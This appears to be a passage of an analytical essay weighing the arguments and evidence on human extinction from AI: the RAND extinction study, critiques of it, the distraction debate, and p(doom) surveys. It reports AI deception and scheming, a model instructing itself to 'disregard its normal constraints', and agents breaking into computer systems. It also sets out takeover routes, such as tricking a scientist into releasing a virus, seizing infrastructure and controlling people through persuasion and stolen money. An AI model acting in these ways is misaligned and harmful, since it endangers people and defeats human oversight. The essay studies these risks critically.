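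Researchers have partly met the demand for testable claims. The experiments that Uuk and colleagues reviewed test models for deception and self-preservation, and they could have found no sign of either. They did find some evidence, but it is weak. The claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is much harder to test, because no number of good results on weaker systems could refute it.

Sceptics should also say what would change their minds, because only a catastrophe could conclusively refute their claim that extinction isn't a credible risk. Richards and colleagues do this better than most, because their checkpoints also serve as warning signs. They would take the danger more seriously if the world were approaching a fully automated economy.

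### Precedents and dates

Richards and colleagues also object that human extinction through AI would be unlike any past extinction. They say species have destroyed others by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming them, or by changing the environment. None of these fits present AI, which gets its resources from people, can't hunt them, and affects the climate only as much as people let it. Richards and colleagues also dispute the claim, often made by people who fear extinction through AI, that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, plants spread and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, including many more intelligent than plants.

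This answers the analogy well, but the analogy is a bad one and Bostrom's argument doesn't need it. Instrumental convergence concerns what a capable planner would have reason to do, whatever happened between species in the past. The plants aren't a reassuring example either, because they caused a mass extinction without intelligence or hostility, by changing the conditions other species depended on.

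Nobody could cite human extinction as a precedent, so only precedents for the steps that might lead to it can answer the complaint that extinction scenarios are too abstract. The closest are the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems. The incidents make it harder to say that nothing of the kind has happened, but they are precedents only for the early steps.

A precedent alone doesn't make a danger urgent. Richards and colleagues point out that asteroids have struck the Earth before, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing another strike because it is so improbable. Probability is the right standard for asteroids, and it should apply to AI too.

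The objection about dates has weakened the most. The Noema essay argued that planning around distant forecasts is impractical because the unknowns multiply the further ahead anyone looks. That was a fair response to the 2023 extinction statement, which gave no date, but recent warnings, including Coxon's and Hubinger's, often give one. In November 2026 Eli Lifland, a co-founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future "within three to 12 months", according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026).

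Critics can now dispute the dates in extinction forecasts. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, though he thinks AI carries many real risks. A date doesn't make a forecast well founded, and a claim that something "might" happen within a year can't be proved wrong. Forecasts of earlier steps are more useful because people can check them. Lifland's group, for example, expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027.

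### When has an unobserved danger deserved action?

The engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* were predicting a disaster that had never happened. The philosopher Huw Price tells their story in an article about AI risk, *Big bang, low bar* (2024). Roger Boisjoly worked for Thiokol, which supplied parts for the shuttle's booster rockets. Six months before the launch, he warned his managers in a memo that rubber seals called O-rings could fail and kill people. The day before the launch in January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Their managers agreed at first. Then NASA officials objected, one of them asking whether he was supposed to wait until April, and the managers overruled the engineers. The cold seals failed and all seven people on board died.

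No shuttle had been lost before, but the warning was specific. The engineers had worked on the system, and they named the part that would fail, the conditions that would make it fail and the likely result. Waiting for a warmer day would also have done little harm.

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the atomic bomb, raised the possibility that the heat of the explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat, and that the reaction might spread around the world. This had never happened, and testing the bomb to find out could have started it. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than it gained energy from fusion, so the fire would go out. The first bomb exploded in July 1945 and the atmosphere didn't burn. The fear was false, but it deserved attention because a mistake would have killed everyone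 and checking it took only some of a few physicists' time.

In both cases the people giving the warning described a physical process that others could examine, which AI researchers can't yet do as well. Price concedes that these researchers are less directly linked to the danger than Boisjoly was, because nobody is about to launch a machine that matches people at most mental tasks. No one has an equation that predicts an AI system's goals the way Bethe's calculations predicted how burning air would behave. The two cases therefore support cheap measures, such as research and testing, more clearly than they support expensive ones.

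Price's general rule is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species. Even at that rate, a risk to 8 billion lives would mean 800 expected deaths.

Richards and colleagues compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal punishment outweighs everything else. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it more important than every other problem. They are right to reject this reasoning, but Price's rule doesn't require treating extinction as infinitely bad. Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% is high enough that, with 8 billion people alive, it would give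 400 million expected deaths if every such catastrophe killed everyone. The remaining dispute is about whether such estimates mean anything. Richards and colleagues call extinction "extremely unlikely" but give no figure, so they can't show that it falls below Price's limit.

The rule is more convincing as a reason to pay attention than as a reason for drastic action. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on how institutions weigh mistakes. An emergency room accepts many false alarms so as not to miss a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go so as not to convict the innocent. Research into extinction risks is like the emergency room, since a false alarm wastes only a modest amount of money and time. A ban on advanced AI would do far more harm if the danger weren't real, because it might prevent the vaccines hoped for in the Persuasion article. There is less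 disagreement about research than the Noema essay's title suggests, since Richards and colleagues want some of this work to continue and object only to making extinction risk a global priority.

### The distraction argument

Their main reason is that attention is limited, since legislatures can pass only so many laws in a year and researchers can study only so many problems. Richards and colleagues add that rules written with a rogue superintelligence in mind may work poorly for other problems. For example, restricting the open release of AI models might keep a dangerous system contained, but it could also make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* also argued that an image of AI as an all-powerful machine attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them.

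Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies direct discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. The second is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does now. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would be a distraction.

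They find little support for the distraction argument. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the growing fear. Executives had power over policy long before this debate, and those in the tobacco and energy industries typically used it to play down risks. Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands, as Google did when it suspended an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the distraction argument were right.

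Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about bias might put money into cleaning training data, which someone worried about extinction might think useless. Their political examples are few and all date from before the alarm of September 2026. The examples show that politicians can deal with present harms while people talk about extinction, but not that the talk has no downside.

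Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk changes what ordinary people worry about. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

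The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't lower ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm. Those ratings rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and didn't change reliably in the third. People in the third experiment thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

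One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction. People who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, this fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

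The experiments are large and the replication makes them more convincing, but they measure how people feel just after reading five headlines. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliament that spends a month on one bill can't spend that month on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly notes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The Noema essay's complaint was partly about regulators and researchers, and nobody has tested that part in a comparable way.

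The distraction argument also assumes that present harms and catastrophe are separate subjects, which some experts dispute. One respondent quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) thought it was a misconception that catastrophic risk comes from rogue AI, since it could come from harms to society that build up slowly. If so, work on present harms is also work on preventing catastrophe.

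Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction has not led to lasting public action, because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Their advice is about persuasion, and extinction could be a real danger even if most people prefer not to hear about it.

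### Who profits from the warning?

Messer (2026) writes in *The death of humanity*, a commentary in Fortune, that "everyone selling you that story is selling you something." Ball complains that journalists assume the technology's makers know best. The warnings haven't deterred investors. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the price rose 17% above the initial offer, The Business Times reported.

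A commercial motive matters when listeners have to take someone's word. Marcus usefully distinguishes Coxon's claims about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, which he was in a position to know, from his claims that were speculative or outside his expertise. Testimony is good evidence when the speaker would have said something different if the facts were different. If a company would warn of extinction whether or not it believed in the danger, because the warning makes its product sound powerful, the warning is very weak evidence.

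But a motive to exaggerate only removes a reason to believe the claim, and is not evidence against it. The motive matters even less when someone sets out an argument in full, as Carlsmith does, because readers can examine his premises without trusting him. The same standard applies to everyone else. A company that wants to avoid regulation has a motive to deny the danger, as tobacco companies did. Risto Uuk, who helped write the analysis by Swoboda and colleagues, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. His affiliation is a reason to check the paper's examples carefully, but not to reject its conclusion.

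### Disagreements that evidence could settle

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined where opposing arguments about AI diverge. They used language models to break down what guests said on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises. On existential risk, they compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments. When two conclusions conflicted, they used the models to look for root disagreements, meaning those that didn't depend on any other disagreement.

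On average, about 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes and effects, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. Nearly 39% of the premises were claims of present fact, so the two sides disagreed about these facts much less often than they mentioned them. Koçak and colleagues think that research and critical tests could narrow the disputes about causes, and that forecasts can be updated as evidence accumulates.

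The study has no category for disagreements about how much evidence is enough, or what kind, but they can appear under other labels. One comparison pairs Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the danger is overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, which is a question of forecasting. They also disagree about whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a disaster recoverable, which is a question of cause and effect.

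A third disagreement is about history. LeCun argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and Yampolskiy replies that an extinction allows no second attempt. The study classes this as a dispute about fact, but it is about standards of evidence. The two men could agree on the whole history of countermeasures and still disagree about whether it is a fair guide to a danger nobody could recover from. The dispute over GPT-2 is also about standards of evidence, so more facts about old models won't settle it unless both sides first agree on what those facts would be evidence of.

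There are reasons for some caution about the percentages. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and what they say in public may not be what convinced them. Human reviewers checked whether the language models had extracted 200 of the arguments faithfully and had no reservations about 196 of them, but they did not check whether the models had classified the disagreements correctly.

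## Could an AI kill everyone if it tried?

Researchers don't need to settle what an AI system would want before studying whether it could kill everyone. In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation published the most concrete attempt by sceptics to study this, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The paper considers only whether an AI could succeed if it tried.

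Vermeer, a physical scientist, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They expected humans to be too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for any tool to kill them all. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but ruling out scenarios could not prove it, because the team might have missed one.

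The researchers worked through how AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change, which people often name as threats to the whole species. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, however many died, if enough people survived to rebuild the population.

### Nuclear war, disease and a hotter planet

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes RAND's report at length, lists three ways AI might bring about a nuclear war. A government might give AI models a part in launch decisions, AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might gain control of the weapons without authorisation. The RAND team then supposed that AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. People are too spread out for the explosions to hit everyone. Even if AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce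 less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The firmest result Vermeer and his colleagues reached was that there is "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

The team was less sure about disease. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. By that estimate, even a disease that spared only one person in a million would not cause extinction, because about 8,000 people would survive. No natural plague has come close to killing that large a share of people. The team thought an attack with an engineered disease might, but that some communities would cut themselves off once they saw what was happening, and AI would need another way to reach them. The team couldn't tell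 whether disease was a likely route to extinction and wouldn't rule it out.

Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, according to Vermeer, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. The team estimated that a mass of these gases smaller than the world's annual plastic production could make all of Earth uninhabitable. They called this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of the starting hypothesis, although they couldn't say what AI would contribute to it. Anyone who tried it would have to hide an enormous industry from international monitors.

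Disease and deliberate warming are therefore the reasons the team could not rule out extinction. An attacker might also combine several methods, so that no single one had to kill everyone. The team adds that a small group of survivors would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened today.

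People sometimes overstate what the study found. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) says the RAND team thought extinction threats probably should be ruled out. Vermeer has since called forecasts of AI extinction "prophecies", but doubting a forecast doesn't mean finding that the event can't happen. In Scientific American, he writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill us all.

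### What the AI would need

The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to carry on without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Present systems are far from able to cause extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published before that summer's break-ins, judged that current AI couldn't even cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

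There is little sign that any AI has the objective of killing everyone. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed new cases of misalignment, including an unreleased model that instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints", according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. That model departed from what its developers intended, but this is very far from trying to kill everyone. A person could give an AI that objective instead, since a few people do want to kill on a huge scale.

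Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks AI could kill everyone without that being its objective. He told CNN that escaped AI systems which wanted more computers and didn't care about people would by default make the world unlivable for humans. Vermeer writes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. Both can be right, because each RAND scenario requires someone to hide a plot or hunt down survivors, whereas Soares is describing machines that build until they have used up what people need to live. The RAND team didn't study that possibility. However, Soares's scenario assumes that the machines already have vast industrial power, which makes the other conditions harder to meet.

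Critics of the extinction scenarios have the most evidence on the control of physical systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 got into computers, not physical systems. In the CNN article that Scripps News carried, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute points out that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to get in on a USB drive. Stuxnet also shows that this isolation can fail if someone carries the drive inside. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, said that laboratory work depends on getting the order and conditions of many steps right, and that one mistake usually ruins it. He added that designs for chemical weapons are openly available, but the weapons remain rare because laws and controls on supplies work. Those controls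 would also hinder an AI system that had to buy its materials through people.

Other infrastructure may be easier to reach. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, with different participants playing senior American officials. They first faced a huge cyberattack, then learned that it came from uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure, including robots and the control systems for water and power. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, and said the country had no plan for finding the affected systems and shutting them down. The scenario assumed the agents had already gained access to these systems, so the exercise is evidence about how prepared governments are, not about whether AI could gain that access.

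AI seems closest to meeting the persuasion condition. Vermeer acknowledges that developers have already observed AI that can scheme and deceive. According to Scripps News, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told CNN that people already ask AI models which laboratory experiments to run, and that he could easily imagine a much smarter model tricking someone into making and releasing a virus. But to meet the RAND condition, an AI would have to do more than fool one scientist. It would have to keep people helping, and keep others from noticing, for as long as the plan took. For example, secretly producing enough gas to overheat the planet would involve many factories, and any of their workers might start asking questions.

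### AI's dependence on people

Every current AI system would soon stop working without people to maintain it. AI needs electricity, cooling, specialised chips, networks and technicians, and the supply chains behind them are often fragile, as Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* points out. Like Richards and colleagues, the article argues that a truly intelligent machine would see that destroying this support would be self-defeating.

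This argument assumes that the AI has a goal of staying in operation, but the RAND team's version doesn't. A plague that killed enough people would also shut down the power stations and data centres, leaving the AI unable to pursue the communities that had isolated themselves. Even an AI indifferent to its own survival would therefore fail to kill everyone. This is good protection against extinction for now, but many people could still die before the power failed.

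Capable robots could remove the protection. Soares worries about machines that build energy infrastructure, factories and more machines like themselves, because people might not notice when they can no longer switch AI off. A RAND paper also treats the combination of advanced AI and agile, dexterous robots as a security risk, though it says the benefits of such robots will outweigh the risks in many settings. So far the evidence favours the sceptics. Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling Optimus, his company's humanoid robot, and nobody has robots that can build and repair one another in large numbers.

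The Live Science essay says that in most scenarios people could stop a dangerous machine by cutting its power, cooling or network connection. That would be easy with one data centre, but much harder if agents had spread through water and electricity systems, as they had in Smith and colleagues' exercise, because people need those systems too.

### The reply to RAND

The Existential Risk Observatory answered the study a month later with *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, which makes two main criticisms.

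One objection to the RAND study is that it considers only known methods. The RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI system would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and warming, and the Observatory doubts that people can predict the plans of something vastly smarter than they are. Soares agrees, and said in a CNN interview republished by Scripps News that he fears an AI that "does not need to take our nukes" because it could develop better weapons of its own. Xing calls this sort of appeal "handwaving". He doesn't mind it in a debate, but thinks legislation needs a chain of physical evidence. A reader who commented on the reply also wanted at least one concrete example.

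The Observatory is right that a list of known methods can't show that people are safe. A careful study in 1930 of whether one bomb could destroy a city would have concluded that it couldn't, because physicists didn't discover nuclear fission until 1938. But inventors of the same period also promised death rays, which never worked. The possibility of an unknown weapon is a reason to be less certain of the RAND conclusion, but it is hardly evidence that such a weapon exists. Parts of the RAND study also apply to weapons nobody has thought of. Its figures for ash and farmland concern only nuclear war, but with any weapon, AI would still have to reach scattered survivors and keep its own machines running.

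The Observatory's other criticism is stronger. Conquerors rarely kill everyone, because they need only show enough force to end resistance. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population. The Observatory argues that an AI system might take control in a similar way, or by manipulating people's beliefs and hiring them with stolen money. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. In a comment under the reply, one defender gives the AI "billions of years" to do it.

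The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country. AI would need a comparable force, whether robots or people willing to obey it, and the Observatory admits that its account of how AI would get one is speculative. The comment about billions of years also assumes that nobody ever regains control.

If AI did take lasting control, though, most of the obstacles in the RAND study would shrink. It wouldn't have to hide factories from inspectors who worked for it, or reach remote villages before the electricity failed. It would still need the objective of causing extinction and machines that could run without people, but it could spend decades building the machines. AI's dependence on human maintainers protects people well today, but in that case it would protect them only until the machines were ready. After that, whether anyone survived would depend on the AI's objectives, which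 the RAND team deliberately left out of its study.

### Survival without power

The RAND finding that extinction is difficult to cause doesn't show that permanent disempowerment is also difficult. Under the study's definition, humanity would survive if 8 billion people lived forever under AI systems they couldn't overrule, or if 800,000 people lived on after a plague. Carlsmith's argument is about humanity permanently losing power, which doesn't require everyone to die.

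Two of the study's four conditions don't apply to that outcome. AI wouldn't need the objective of causing extinction, because almost any goal gives it a reason to seek power, a tendency called instrumental convergence. It also wouldn't need to manage without human maintainers, since people could keep running the power stations under its direction. The other two conditions, control of physical systems and the ability to persuade or deceive, still apply, and even the sceptical Live Science essay describes influence as the most likely way for advanced AI to exert control. Nobody has to die for this to happen, and it may not be sudden, as a contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* points out.

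Vermeer doesn't deny the danger, and he helped write up the exercise about uncontrolled agents. But in the extinction study, his team asked a narrower question than the one that worries most of the researchers the study was meant to answer.

### Why Vermeer rejects a halt

Vermeer says the mere possibility of extinction is not reason enough to stop developing AI. People care a great deal about the benefits AI is likely to bring, and he doesn't think they should give these up to avoid a catastrophe that is "potential but highly uncertain". The Observatory thinks waiting to see would be irresponsible. It points out that the RAND report treats two of the ways AI might cause a nuclear war as serious risks, and excludes them from the extinction threats only because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

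Vermeer weighs the benefits of AI only against the risk of extinction. If nuclear war and permanent disempowerment also count, the case for giving up or delaying some of those benefits is stronger. A halt also need not mean giving up AI altogether. Coxon called for a temporary ban on improving models, which would let people keep the systems they already have.

Instead of a halt, Vermeer recommends cutting the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics. These measures would make people safer whether the attacker was an AI, a government or a terrorist. He also recommends AI safety research, even to people who doubt that AI could cause extinction, because it would reduce smaller harms that are more certain to happen. Only the safety research would help against an AI that took control without using nuclear weapons, greenhouse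 gases or a pandemic.

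## Do the probability estimates mean anything?

Vermeer calls an AI catastrophe "highly uncertain", but the case for or against a halt depends on how likely it is. Giving up some of AI's benefits could be sensible to avoid a one in ten chance of disaster, but would be foolish to avoid a one in a billion chance. Researchers use the term p(doom) for a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and published values range from around 0.1% to more than 50%.

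### Where the figures come from

Most of the figures in the news are personal judgements, like Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50% and gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, and considers even that risk absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

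These people are not all estimating the same thing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the risk of something going "catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Such a catastrophe need not mean extinction or even a permanent loss of control. Williams's figure assumes that nobody regulates or slows down AI. Someone could accept it, think there was only a one in seven chance of that happening, see no danger otherwise, and end up with a p(doom) of 10%.

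Other people calculate a figure from parts, as Carlsmith did when he multiplied the probabilities of his six premises. Bates, in the contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, allowed for such probabilities being wrong by factors of ten or more and arrived at about 1.6%. A calculation like this helps show which step matters most, but every input is still somebody's judgement.

### The 2022 tournament

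The most elaborate attempt to compare these judgements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 people from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Some participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate or disease. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions on subjects such as world politics.

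The organisers put experts and superforecasters together in teams. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives for accurate predictions and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. A correct prediction of extinction can't be rewarded afterwards, so on the long-range questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to the same answer.

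The AI experts and superforecasters didn't converge on an estimate. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and three-quarters of superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Few people in either group changed their minds, even though they could win money by persuading others.

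The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried participants, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. They worked together to find the questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates most. This is a better use of the estimates than averaging them, because people can check the answers decades before 2100.

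### The newest surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026, though the answers date from December 2024. AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and set no deadline. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% for the survey a year earlier, which covered 2,778 researchers.

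The doubling is less dramatic than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, and when AI Impacts pooled three wordings of the question, only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. The median would have fallen below 10% if slightly more of them had given a lower answer. The answers also come only from researchers who chose to reply, about a tenth of the 19,874 invited. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because it drew its list from journals and conferences where those companies now publish less.

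The estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In the same survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they didn't expect the chance that every occupation could be automated to reach 50% until 2098. The two events sound almost the same, yet the dates are 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. If people's answers about automation depend this much on phrasing, their answers about extinction probably do as well.

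In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The table gives the median answers. Those for slow and rapid progress come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the others come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

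| Group and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Killing a tenth of humanity is much easier than killing everyone, so the panel's estimates for sudden extinction should be lower than these. Yet the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave a 10% probability to an outcome that sounds worse. That question also covered disempowerment and had no deadline, which explains some of the difference. The choice of respondents probably explains some of the rest. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the audience for a public event on AI risk at Harvard was asked a similar question beforehand, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. People who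 attend such an event are likely to be worried already.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' estimates but widened their stated uncertainty. The match with the human median only weakly confirms that median, since the models learned from what people have written, including about p(doom).

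### The case against using the figures

In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore all these numbers. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence before acting on it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people have forgotten to ask about AI because a percentage looks like the result of a method.

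Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Human extinction through AI has no such class. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is informative about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the trend would probably give a very low probability of extinction, but only for present technology, not for the future systems people fear.

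A reliable theory can sometimes make up for missing precedents. No one has recorded an asteroid strike big enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. They know how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests helps them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI, where the unknowns are technical progress and how governments respond to it.

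The remaining reason to believe an estimate is trust in the forecaster. Someone with a good record on elections may deserve belief without giving reasons, but that record is poor evidence of skill at predicting something as different as human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always reports the truth. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one in a million event. Their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and each of those affects the score very little. Under the common logarithmic scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence which forecaster was better.

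This calculation compares total scores, but a quicker way to detect the exaggerator is to look only at the events she rated at 1%. If 1% was right each time, the chance that none of 300 unrelated events would happen is about 5%, so that result would be evidence that she exaggerates. Exaggeration of small risks is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Their point about different subjects is harder to answer, because a forecaster could be excellent on 300 unlikely floods and coups and still be bad at forecasting AI.

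Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people with a high p(doom) may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives unsure forecasters a reason to choose the upper end of their range, because anyone who gives an event a probability of zero incurs an infinite penalty if it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they set these aside because they think those who want to restrict freedom must justify their figures. Even if they are right about that, it doesn't establish whether the true risk is lower.

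Vermeer called extinction forecasts prophecies in 2026 for a similar reason. They look quantitative, but the Los Angeles Times quotes him as saying that they all depend on "critical untestable assumptions" about how events would lead to extinction. This criticism is fair for the last steps, such as what a superintelligence would do once nobody could stop it, but less fair for the early ones, because researchers can test whether trained models deceive people or resist correction. Confident dismissals are forecasts too, and they also need untestable assumptions. An example is the claim in the headline above Vermeer's remarks that AI bots "won't extinguish humanity on their own".

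### Why survival proves so little

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 10% per decade and another at 0.4%, and both think the risk is the same every year. The chance of surviving one year is the tenth root of the chance of surviving ten, which is 0.9^(1/10), or about 0.9895, for the pessimist and 0.996^(1/10), or about 0.9996, for the optimist. Both therefore expect humanity to survive the year. If it does, someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should lower the pessimist's chance of being right from 50% to about 49.7%, because the ratio of the two survival probabilities is about 0.99.

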